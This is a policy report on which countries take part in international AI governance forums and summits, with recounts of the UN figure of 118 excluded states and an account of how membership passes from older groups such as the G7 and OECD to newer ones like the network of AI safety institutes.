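# Who takes part in international forums on AI governance: inherited networks, deliberate choices and the countries left out

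## Where do governments discuss frontier AI, and what does it mean to take part?

International AI governance consists of the meetings governments hold on artificial intelligence, the principles and treaties they agree on, and the bodies they set up to study or test AI systems. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted an early and important set of AI principles. Many more initiatives followed, and by October 2023 the advocacy group Global Partners Digital had found more than fifty, according to Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*. Some admit every country and one admits only seven, and most countries are absent from the forums that deal with the most capable systems. Organisers may have kept countries out on purpose, or may simply have invited whoever belonged to the previous group. A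 country may also have a seat but lack the staff to make use of it.

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most powerful systems of the day, so a model that counts as frontier this year may not in two years. Some papers use the term "advanced AI" instead, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) extends it to specialised systems. Few organisations can build frontier systems. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman points out that a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

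Countries that build no frontier AI are still affected by it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how much of the world depends on imported AI systems that were trained largely on Western data and often fit local conditions badly. European Union standards also tend to spread to other countries, whether or not those countries had a say in them, a pattern scholars call the Brussels effect. Both points apply to all AI, but frontier systems add risks that cross borders. For example, someone with a model that is good at breaking into computer networks can attack a hospital in a country that has no influence over the model's safeguards. Okolo and Raji use the term "Global Majority", which they define by economic marginalisation and race. The more common term is the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin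 America, the Caribbean and the Pacific.

### The main forums

Forums differ first of all in who controls admission. A standing club, such as the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, has fixed or selectively admitted members. An invitation summit has no members, so the host decides whom to invite. A universal forum is open to every UN member state on formally equal terms.

| Forum | Kind | Began | Countries | Who decides on entry | Subject |
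|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Standing club | 2023 (the G7 itself: 1970s) | 7 | The seven governments | Frontier |
| OECD | Standing club | 1960 | 38 | OECD Council | AI in general |
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | Standing club | June 2020 | 46, plus the EU | Existing members, by consensus | AI in general |
| Bletchley summit | Invitation summit | November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | United Kingdom | Frontier |
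| Seoul summit | Invitation summit | May 2024 | 28, plus the EU | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Frontier, with innovation and inclusion |
| Paris summit | Invitation summit | February 2025 | Over 90 (forecast) | France, with India as co-host | AI in general |
| Delhi summit | Invitation summit | February 2026 | Up to 92 signatories, organisations included | India | AI in general |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Standing club | November 2024 | 9, plus the EU | Member governments | Frontier |
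| Council of Europe AI convention | Standing club | September 2024 | 20 signatories, plus the EU | Council of Europe, with the consent of all parties | AI in general |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Universal forum | August 2025 | 193 | No one: all UN members may take part | AI in general |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Published totals for Bletchley vary slightly because the host and the European Union are easy to miscount. Velasco and colleagues list 28 invited participants, including the EU, so adding the United Kingdom gives 28 countries. Their figure of more than 90 countries at the Paris summit is what they expected, since they wrote before it took place. For Delhi, Sengupta reports 92 signatures on the final declaration, but this total includes international organisations, so fewer than 92 countries signed.

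The OECD and GPAI keep firmer records of who belongs. The OECD started with 20 countries and now has 38, with eight more in accession talks. Its Council decides whether to invite a candidate after a technical review of the candidate's laws and policies. Fourteen countries and the EU founded GPAI, a partnership for responsible AI, which joined forces with the OECD in July 2024. It reached 46 countries when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined, according to OECD figures for February 2026. Under the conditions in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, an applicant must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show an active record on responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate experts in the subject, and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an application.

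The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has the most complicated rules for joining. Its AI convention is a binding treaty, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the EU and, most recently, Albania, which signed on 15 June 2026. Only the EU has ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Eunews. Eleven states from outside the organisation helped to draft the text, none of them African. Any other outside state, a group that includes most of the world's governments, cannot join until the treaty is in force, and then only if every party agrees to invite it, under Article 31 as the Council of Europe quotes it.

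No government has to apply to take part in the UN Global Dialogue. The General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts, and it held its first session in July 2026, according to the OECD's *AI initiatives from United Nations*. That same month, 29 countries signed an agreement to found another body, the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

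To see who is absent, we need to consider a forum's subject as much as its size. The forums that concentrate on frontier systems are small. The largest of them, the Bletchley and Seoul summits, brought together 28 of the UN's 193 member states. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists nine countries and the EU as members of the network of safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The one forum open to all covers AI in general. A government can therefore take part in global AI governance without having attended any meeting devoted to the most capable systems.

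Sorting forums into "frontier" and "general" takes some judgement. Velasco and colleagues put the G7 with the OECD, GPAI and the UN among forums without a specific focus on the most capable systems. That is fair for the G7's AI work as a whole, but its Hiroshima AI Process belongs on the frontier side. The G7 set up the process in 2023 to discuss rules for advanced AI systems, and agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct there, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Paris summit is harder to place, because it included the publication of an international scientific report on AI safety but most of its programme covered other subjects. Governments can also raise frontier systems at the UN Dialogue, which has a broad remit.

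### Attending, endorsing and setting the agenda

Even within a single forum, governments can take part in very different ways. They can attend meetings, endorse the result by signing or publicly supporting it, or set the agenda by deciding what the others will discuss and which draft they will work from.

Brazil's role as an observer at the March 2026 meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in Tokyo is an example of attendance alone. The Friends Group is a voluntary group of countries that support the G7's work on advanced AI, and joining it is an example of endorsement. It began in May 2024, the year after the G7 agreed the principles and the code of conduct, so countries that joined were supporting texts that seven governments had already settled. The host of a summit is the clearest example of agenda-setting. France added the future of work, innovation and culture to the programme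 in Paris, and Velasco and colleagues find that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities.

A country can endorse a process without attending its meetings, or attend without endorsing it, so endorsement is not simply a step above attendance. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that the Friends Group had 66 members in March 2026 (the official count is of "countries and region") and that 34 of them attended the meeting in Tokyo. The other 32 supported the process without attending, and Brazil attended although it was not a member.

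A summit can also admit some participants to only part of its discussions. All 28 invited participants joined the first day at Bletchley and signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group met at the level of heads of government and agreed a further statement on safety testing. The Seoul summit repeated this arrangement with the same smaller group. A list of the Declaration's 29 signatories, including the British hosts, would not show which of them belonged to that group.

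Most statistics on participation have the same problem, because governments publish signatures and memberships but seldom disclose who wrote the first draft. For example, Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that a hundred states were party to none of seven leading AI initiatives. The estimate counts the states that were absent, but it cannot show how much influence the other countries had.

### Inertia and design

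Institutional inertia is the tendency of a new forum to inherit the members, contacts and habits of older ones without a fresh decision about who belongs. This can happen without ill will, because an official with a few months to arrange a ministerial meeting starts from the previous meeting's contact list, and the ministries on it know the format and reply quickly. Deliberate design is a decision by organisers to admit some countries and leave out others for a stated or evident reason. They might admit a country because it is home to a leading AI company, or exclude one because they distrust its government.

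Inertia and deliberate design should leave different traces. If inertia is at work, the carry-over share, meaning the share of a new forum's member countries that already belonged to a given older group, should be high. Membership should also stay the same when the subject changes, with little sign that anyone discussed it, and newcomers should join slowly, through the older group's procedures. If the design is deliberate, organisers should be able to state their criteria, and someone should be able to explain why a country that nearly qualified was left out. There should also be guests or omissions that could not have been predicted from the older lists, and membership should change when the host or purpose changes.

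The first three summits allow a small test of these signs. Between Bletchley and Seoul, the official theme widened from safety to include innovation and inclusivity, but the participants stayed the same, a carry-over share of 100 per cent. This is what we would expect from inertia, though the test is weak because the meetings were only six months apart and the United Kingdom helped to organise both. The change at Paris looks like design, because the summit had a new lead host and a much wider programme, and the expected number of countries more than tripled.

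A high carry-over share cannot by itself show whether membership was inherited or deliberately chosen, because two groups may overlap simply because their organisers wanted the same countries for the same reason. The memo by Velasco and colleagues proposes a core group for future summits, chosen by explicit criteria that include national AI capabilities, legal authority over the companies that build the leading systems, expert talent and regulation. The provisional list has fifteen countries and the EU, all of which had been at Bletchley. Its carry-over share is therefore 100 per cent, the same as the Seoul list's, but Velasco and colleagues gave reasons for their selection and left out thirteen of the Bletchley countries.

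Inertia also involves some choice. The organisers in Seoul controlled their own invitations, and no rule obliged them to keep the Bletchley list, so reusing it was a decision, even if nobody spent long on it. Inertia and deliberate choice differ by degree, depending on how far the organisers reconsidered the list and whether they had the time and freedom to do so. Minutes and correspondence would be the best evidence of this, but governments rarely release them, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

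Some arrangements are both deliberate and inherited. GPAI deliberately requires new members to adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, with the stated purpose of ensuring a commitment to shared values. The rule also ties entry to a text that an older and smaller group adopted in 2019, and it applies to each new applicant without anyone having to reconsider who should belong.

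## How many countries are left out, and how sound is the count?

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General set up a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, to recommend how the world might govern AI. Many later publications repeat a figure from its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The advisory body counted how many of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN each of the 193 UN member states was party to. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none.

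The seven are the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 68 countries fall in between, and most of these were party to only one initiative (21 countries) or two (23). The 118 come overwhelmingly from the Global South. They include 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia and the Pacific Group, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. They also include one of the 23 Eastern European states, but none of the 29 members of the Western European and Others Group, which also covers North America, Australia and New Zealand.

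The advisory body's chart identifies only the top seven countries, but the rest can be worked out from membership and signature lists. For example, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) sets out who drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. The table below and all later recounts are this report's own calculations. The table reproduces the whole published distribution and all five regional totals, so it very probably matches the list the advisory body used.

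| Initiative | UN members | What made a country "party" | Countries on no other list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | 46 | Adhering to the text, at any date | Colombia, Egypt |
| G20 AI Principles (2019) | 19 | Belonging to the G20, a group of large economies | Russia, South Africa |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2022–2024) | 56 | Sitting in the drafting group | 16, among them Albania, Georgia and Uruguay |
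| GPAI Ministerial Declaration (2022) | 28 | Belonging to GPAI | Senegal |
| G7 Ministers' Statement (2023) | 7 | Belonging to the G7 | None |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 | Endorsing the text as a summit guest or host | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 | Endorsing the text as a summit guest or host | None |

The seven lists have 211 entries between them, but these come from only 75 different countries.

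### How the choice of initiatives affects the figure

The number of countries party to all the initiatives in the sample and the number party to none both depend heavily on which initiatives the advisory body picked. Adding an initiative can only lower these numbers or leave them unchanged, because any country it includes no longer counts as party to none, and any country it leaves out no longer counts as party to all.

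The count leaves out the UN's own texts, a decision that affected the result more than any other. In 2021, the members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote, in the name of all 193 members. Including either resolution would reduce the number of countries left out from 118 to zero.

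The choice is still defensible. Universal adoption is weak evidence of a government's part in a text, and Natorski describes how Iran and Russia tried to obstruct the UNESCO negotiations before the recommendation passed. If every country scored, the measure could not distinguish between them. But the finding then applies only to a particular set of forums outside the UN, and does not show that 118 countries have no part in international AI governance at all.

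The advisory body also left out regional initiatives and did not count a country as involved merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. This raises the figure too. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and if membership counted as involvement, all 48 African countries on the list would come off it, leaving 70. The rule is harder on Africa than on Europe, because the sample includes the convention of the Council of Europe, which is also a regional organisation. The convention was presumably included because eleven outside states helped to draft it.

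Another difficulty is that the advisory body defined "party" as having endorsed the relevant intergovernmental text, but for the convention it counted the drafting group. A country that spent two years negotiating a treaty therefore counts the same as one that signed a summit declaration written by another government. Sixteen countries are among the 75 only because they sat in the drafting group. If the convention were left out, the number of absent countries would rise from 118 to 134, and the number of absent Eastern European states from 1 to 11. Some of the contrast between Europe and the rest of the world therefore comes from the sample, although 48 African states would be missing either way.

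Counting only negotiators throughout would raise the figure further, but nobody can say by how much without drafting records. Egypt, for example, is among the 75 only because it adhered to principles that the OECD's members had adopted.

Including the G7 and the G20, whose membership is closed by design, does not inflate the count of 118 countries left out. Removing the G7 would leave the count unchanged, because all seven members appear on other lists. Removing the G20 would raise it to 120, because Russia and South Africa appear on no other list.

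The closed groups also affect the other headline number, the seven countries that were party to all seven initiatives, which largely reflects the size of the G7. With the G7 in the sample, the number could not have exceeded seven. Without it, the number would be nine, because Australia and Türkiye missed only the G7. Dropping the G20 as well would add Israel, the Netherlands and Spain, for a total of twelve.

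Finally, according to the United Nations report, the seven initiatives have overlapping membership, so they will reach fewer countries than a more varied sample would. The sample includes no initiative led by China. About 40 states, mainly from the Global South, took part in workshops under China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Natorski, but China has not published the full list. The sample also leaves out the United States' declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. Adding such initiatives would probably lower the count of 118, but we cannot say by how much without the Chinese list.

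### Adding the Paris and Delhi declarations

The advisory body's sample ends with the Seoul summit of May 2024, so it leaves out the two later summits with the longest lists of signatories.

The list of Paris signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) contains 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. One of the 58 is the Vatican, which is not a UN member. Of the other 57 states, 52 were already among the advisory body's 75. Adding the remaining five (Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Morocco and Thailand) reduces the number of countries left out from 118 to 113. Natorski puts the number of endorsing countries at more than 60, so a fuller list might lower the 113 slightly. The African Union Commission's signature does not change this figure, because the advisory body did not count countries through the African Union.

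The Delhi list is longer and kept growing after the summit. It had 88 names on 21 February 2026. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Sengupta's later total is 92. The endorsers' lists from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) and the Embassy of India in Belgrade (2026) number the countries differently, probably because they date from different days.

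The recount matched 73 of the 92 names, using those two lists, the IANS report, The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) and The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Two of the 73 are organisations: the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Of the other 71, all countries, 25 are among the original 118. Two of these, Cambodia and Morocco, had already signed in Paris, so the New Delhi Declaration removes another 23 from the 118, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Iran, Nepal and Tanzania.

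That leaves at most 90 countries party to none of the nine initiatives. The 19 unmatched signatures could remove at most 19 of these, leaving 71. If they follow the same pattern as the matched ones, the true number is in the mid-80s.

| Initiatives counted | Party to none | Africa (of 54) | Asia and the Pacific (of 54) | Latin America and the Caribbean (of 33) | Eastern Europe (of 23) | Western Europe and others (of 29) |
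|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original seven | 118 | 48 | 44 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| The seven plus Paris | 113 | 46 | 41 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| The seven plus Paris and Delhi | 71 to 90 | Up to 39 | Up to 31 | Up to 19 | Up to 1 | 0 |
| Bletchley, Seoul and the G7 only | 163 | 51 | 45 | 30 | 22 | 15 |

Two summits whose hosts welcomed broad participation thus shortened the list by at least 28 countries, about a quarter. All 28 are in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean. The change is real but required little of governments, since a country could leave the list by endorsing one voluntary declaration, even if it had not helped to write it.

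### Counting only the forums on frontier AI

The last row of the table gives a very different picture. It leaves out Paris and Delhi because neither text is about frontier systems, and the OECD, G20, GPAI and Council of Europe entries because they concern AI in general. The Delhi text, as it appears in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, does not mention frontier systems.

Two summit texts and the G7 statement remain. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the EU. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) lists 27 countries and the EU. Brazil, China and Ireland are only on the first list. Mexico is only on the second, as was New Zealand until it joined the Bletchley commitment in October 2024. Together the two lists contain 30 countries.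 The G7 and the network of safety institutes add no other countries, so 163 of the 193 UN members are left out.

These lists also correct the carry-over share between Bletchley and Seoul, which was 100 per cent based on the participant lists in the memo by Velasco and colleagues. Of the 27 countries named in the Seoul statement, 25 had been at Bletchley, so the share was 93 per cent.

Basing the count on the frontier texts instead of the original seven initiatives adds 45 countries to those left out, few of them in the Global South. Fifteen are in the Western European and Others Group and 21 are in Eastern Europe. Countries such as Sweden, Poland and Norway belong to many AI forums but signed neither summit text. But the EU signed both, and 21 of the 45 are EU members. If its signature covered them, 142 countries would be left out. The choice of sample makes little difference for most African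 states, because 48 are missing from the broad sample and 51 from the narrow one.

The result also depends on whether to count the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members support the G7's texts on advanced AI. It had 66 members in March 2026, or 65 countries if the "region" in the official count is the EU. At least 16 of the 30 frontier signatories are members, according to Natorski's description of the group, and Brazil attended the March meeting only as an observer. The two lists together therefore cover 66 to 79 countries and leave out 114 to 127.

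That is close to the advisory body's original figure, but it rests on a weak form of participation, since the G7 had settled those texts before the group existed. About 120 countries are absent if later support for a finished text counts as taking part, and 163 if a country must have attended a summit on frontier AI. The second number is the better guide to which countries were present for discussions of frontier AI.

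### The Global Index for AI Safety

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from a group of Beijing research institutes under Yi Zeng, rates a much smaller set of 40 countries on their readiness for AI safety. Its measure of international participation includes five government items. Six countries have all five: France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Zeng co-led, says that only six countries have signed all five key declarations and initiatives on AI safety. This wording is loose, because two of the five are texts from the REAIM summits on military AI and another is the first meeting of the network of safety institutes, which a country could attend but not sign. The remaining two are the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Without the military texts,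 the count rises to eight, with the addition of Australia and Canada.

The choice of countries limits the index more than the choice of texts does. Only two of its 40 countries, Malaysia and Thailand, are among the advisory body's 118, and South Africa is the only African country in the index. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, but the index does not cover them. It therefore cannot show how many countries are shut out of AI governance, and its figure of "six of 40" does not confirm the figure of "seven of 193".

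Participation in forums on frontier AI is low even among rich, well-connected countries. Of the 40 countries in the index, 15, including Belgium, Norway and Sweden, took part in none of the three items on frontier AI.

### Why "118" is a 2024 figure

Publications from 2025 and 2026 still give the number 118, but few are based on a new count. *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* (Lennon, UN News, September 2025) correctly attributes it to a 2024 UN report. Chesterman's 2026 review rounds the same estimate to a hundred. The World Internet Conference's November 2025 report cites the UN but describes the seven initiatives as "proposed in recent years" and the 118 countries as completely absent from them, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for a current count.

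The figure of 118 is out of date because the newest item in the sample is from May 2024. It counts Thailand and Morocco as party to no initiative, although both signed in Paris, and Ethiopia and Nepal, although both signed in Delhi. Membership of the original seven initiatives has also changed, with GPAI alone growing from 28 countries to 46.

The Pioneer reports that about 118 countries took part in the 2026 Delhi summit. This figure could be confused with the 118 countries missing from seven initiatives in 2024.

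## How do the members of old groups become the members of new ones?

In September 2024, the United States named nine countries and the EU as the first members of an international network of AI safety institutes. Eight of the nine countries had been founding members of GPAI in 2020, and five belong to the G7. An overlap like this can arise without a plan, through ordinary administrative steps that each seem reasonable to the officials who take them.

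### How a guest list passes from one forum to the next

An organiser who starts from an earlier meeting's contact list also inherits its gaps. Countries on the list stay unless someone objects, and someone has to propose any others. Velasco and colleagues note that the AI summits have relied heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly. A host short of time cannot consider 193 candidate countries one by one, so the list becomes harder to change.

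The negotiators also tend to know each other. Each G7 leader has a personal representative, known as a sherpa, who spends months preparing the annual summit with the other six sherpas. Specialist officials are a similarly small group. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from a research centre in Washington, says that the G7, the OECD, GPAI, the UN and other bodies all compete for the time of the few government staff with credible expertise in AI governance. These officials learn whom they can trust and can settle part of a text before the formal meeting starts. An official from a country outside these forums has to build these relationships from scratch.

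A forum's formal admission rules often favour applicants that resemble its existing members. A government that has worked with the OECD for years can meet GPAI's entry conditions with little extra work, while others may first have to change their policies and find specialists. The OECD's accession review has a similar effect, since existing members wrote the standards that candidates have to meet.

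GPAI grew from 28 countries to 46 mostly by taking in members of an older group, the OECD. Of the 28, 22 were also in the OECD, and the decision to join forces with the OECD brought in its other 16 members, out of the 18 countries that GPAI gained. Few members of either body are from the Global South. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* (2023) named only four such countries in the OECD (Mexico, Turkey, Colombia and Costa Rica) and five in GPAI (Mexico, Turkey, Brazil, India and Senegal).

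Governments that draft one text are also likely to draft the next. According to CSIS, for example, when the G7 wanted to add detail to the Hiroshima code of conduct, it worked with the OECD, whose members already had AI principles. This is sensible because people who negotiated the earlier wording know which disputes it was meant to settle. But newcomers have to work with definitions they did not help choose.

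Finally, organisers ask experts for advice, and experts tend to recommend people from institutions they know. There is less evidence for this step, because governments seldom publish the advice they receive. The memo by Velasco and colleagues gives a partial view of how it might work. Its proposals on who should attend future summits drew on a workshop that included organisers of earlier summits, and its 30 authors all worked at institutions in Europe, North America or China. The people advising on wider participation therefore came from a fairly narrow set of places, though this does not show that any of them favoured a colleague.

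### Why the pattern persists

Political scientists use the term "path dependence" for processes in which earlier events shape later ones. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, considers this definition too loose because it can mean little more than that history matters. He reserves the term for processes with increasing returns, in which each step in one direction makes further steps in that direction more likely because the benefits of continuing grow relative to those of the alternatives.

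Pierson illustrates the idea with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The chance of drawing red is one in two at first. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance rises to two in three. After a second red, it is three in four.

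Nobody can predict the final mix at the start, because after 100 draws every number of red draws from 0 to 100 is equally likely. But the mix soon becomes stable. The first draw moves the share of red balls from 50 per cent to 67 or 33 per cent, whereas the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. Early accidents therefore do not cancel out, and the process can settle on a worse result than another it could have reached.

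When the same governments keep meeting, they build up contacts, shared definitions and working habits that make the next meeting easier. A new group would have to start without these. Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to such increasing returns, and his reasons fit AI forums well. A government gains little by moving to a new forum unless others move too. Formal institutions are hard to change, and those who hold authority can use it to strengthen their position, for example by writing the admission rules. It is also hard to tell whether a different arrangement would have worked better.

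The urn is an imperfect model, because chance had little to do with who founded the G7, and it was predictable that such countries would want to discuss a new technology together. But timing matters in both cases, since it is easier to add countries when a forum is new than after years of joint work. Similarly, Adan argues that early agreements can lock in ways of framing the problem that make it much harder to win wider support later.

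Some proposed reforms would make switching even harder. Velasco and colleagues suggest that their proposed core group choose summit hosts from its own members, two years in advance, and set the agenda for frontier AI discussions. CSIS recommends that influence within the network of safety institutes reflect each member's contribution, which it expects would put the United States and the United Kingdom in charge. Both ideas have practical advantages, since hosts need time to prepare and contributors want a return on their money. But countries outside the group would miss the meetings where members gain the experience that qualifies them to lead. Okolo and Raji describe a similar cycle on a larger scale, in which countries with more AI investment gain more power over governance, which helps them protect their lead.

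### From the G7 to the safety institutes

The network of safety institutes has its origins in older groups. In 2018, when Canada chaired the G7, Canada and France launched the initiative that became GPAI. France took over the chair the following year. GPAI formally began in June 2020, and its 14 founding countries were the seven G7 members plus Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea.

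The Hiroshima AI Process followed in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7. The leaders asked for cooperation with the OECD and GPAI, but only the seven governments and the EU agreed the resulting texts, so participation had narrowed again.

Membership widened slightly in November 2023 with the smaller leaders' group at Bletchley, which met again at Seoul. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes a virtual session for leaders on 21 May and a meeting of digital ministers the next day. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, but only ten countries and the EU joined the leaders' agreement on safety institutes.

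The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the ten countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders expressed a shared ambition to develop an international network "among key partners". The statement was an annex to a declaration in which they also supported putting the Hiroshima code of conduct into practice, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

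All seven G7 members were in the leaders' group, and all ten countries in the group were founding members of GPAI. Eleven of GPAI's founding countries attended Bletchley, and all of them except India were in the leaders' group.

Some of these groups are more clearly linked than others. The leaders at Seoul explicitly built on the Hiroshima code and the earlier leaders' session at Bletchley. But no rule gave GPAI's founders a place in either session, so the match between the founders and the sessions' participants is only circumstantial evidence that one group grew out of the other.

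The membership changed before the network first met. *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (US Department of Commerce, 2024) lists Kenya as an initial member, although it had not signed the statement at Seoul, and omits Germany and Italy, which had signed it. The announcement gives no reason. Germany and Italy may have been content to let the EU represent them, although France joined in its own right.

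The members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that in late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. In July 2026, AISI still listed the original members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

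### How Kenya joined

Kenya joined through the United States. On 24 April 2024, the US Department of Commerce, which housed the American AI safety institute, issued a joint statement with Kenya's digital ministry (Digital Policy Alert, *Announced US-Kenya cooperation agreement on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Upskilling*). Among many plans for data, skills and trade, the *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* mentions "potential engagement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute".

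A firmer plan followed on 23 May, during President William Ruto's visit to Washington, two days after the leaders' session at Seoul. The White House's *Kenya State Visit to the United States* (2024) announced that the American institute would work with Kenya's Imagine Tech and Action Lab, which it described as the institute's Kenyan equivalent. Kenya intended to join the growing network of institutes through this collaboration. The plan was part of a much broader partnership. On the same day, President Joe Biden told Congress that he planned to make Kenya a Major Non-NATO Ally, the first in sub-Saharan Africa. The visit also produced a new bilateral dialogue on AI and plans to cooperate on semiconductors.

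Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* gives more credit to Kenya's own diplomacy. Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024, a month before the joint statement. Thigo was already a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, and Kenya co-sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI that March. These efforts probably made Kenya a more attractive partner. But some of Opoku's other evidence comes too late to explain Kenya's admission, including the national AI strategy of March 2025 and a UN environmental resolution that Kenya championed that December.

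An interest in AI safety does not set Kenya apart either. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) compared national strategies and 35 public statements by African governments and the African Union. They found that Kenya, South Africa and Morocco gave relatively more weight to governance and responsible use, and that Morocco went furthest in emphasising the risks of advanced AI. Yet Morocco and South Africa do not belong to the network. Nor do Nigeria and Rwanda, which attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, as Kenya did. The best explanation for Kenya's membership is that it had an active envoy and that the American government was willing to bring it in.

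### How much of each forum was inherited

We can use the carry-over share to compare forums. Seven of the network's nine founding countries were OECD members, a share of 78 per cent, and the exceptions were Kenya and Singapore. Only 20 per cent of all UN members (38 of 193) belong to the OECD. The table gives the same calculation for other forums and older groups, counting only countries and not the EU.

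| Forum | Countries | Already in the G7 | Already in the OECD | Already a founder of GPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI at its founding (2020) | 14 | 7 (50%) | 12 (86%) | Not applicable |
| Bletchley summit (2023) | 28 | 7 (25%) | 16 (57%) | 11 (39%) |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (2024) | 10 | 7 (70%) | 9 (90%) | 10 (100%) |
| Network of safety institutes (2024) | 9 | 5 (56%) | 7 (78%) | 8 (89%) |
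| All UN members, for comparison | 193 | 7 (4%) | 38 (20%) | 14 (7%) |

If the network's nine countries were a random draw from all UN members, they would include about two OECD members on average, and seven or more only about once in 5,000 draws. This result rules out very little, because nobody believes that governments choose partners at random.

A better comparison is with the 28 countries at Bletchley, because all nine members of the network had been there. Sixteen of the 28 were OECD members. Nine countries chosen at random from the 28 would include seven or more OECD members about 13 per cent of the time, so knowing whether a country at Bletchley was in the OECD helps little in predicting whether it joined the network.

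Membership of the leaders' group is far more informative. Eight of the nine came from the ten countries in that group, which would happen only about once in 8,400 random draws of nine from the 28. This is unsurprising, since the leaders had agreed to create the network, but it suggests that the important selection took place earlier, when the organisers at Bletchley decided who would stay for the second day.

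Only seven of the OECD's 38 members joined the network (18 per cent), compared with five of the G7's seven (71 per cent) and eight of the ten countries in the leaders' group (80 per cent). The network's high share of OECD members therefore probably arose indirectly, because the G7 countries and most of their close partners also belong to the OECD.

### Could AI capability explain the overlap?

Rich countries are more likely both to belong to the OECD and to have strong AI industries, so the same countries might keep meeting because they are the ones with something to contribute. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this explanation, finding that the governments that moved early on AI governance tend to be in places where AI research is concentrated. It also argues that like-minded economic and security alliances are best placed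 to cooperate deeply on AI, so trust is a third possible explanation, alongside inheritance and capability.

To separate these explanations, we need cases in which they predict different members. If capability means having companies that build advanced models, China would be near the top of any list. It had also attended Bletchley, but Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted its absence from the network. Capability was therefore not enough to secure a place, but either inertia or distrust could have kept China out. When announcing the members, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, spoke of coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners".

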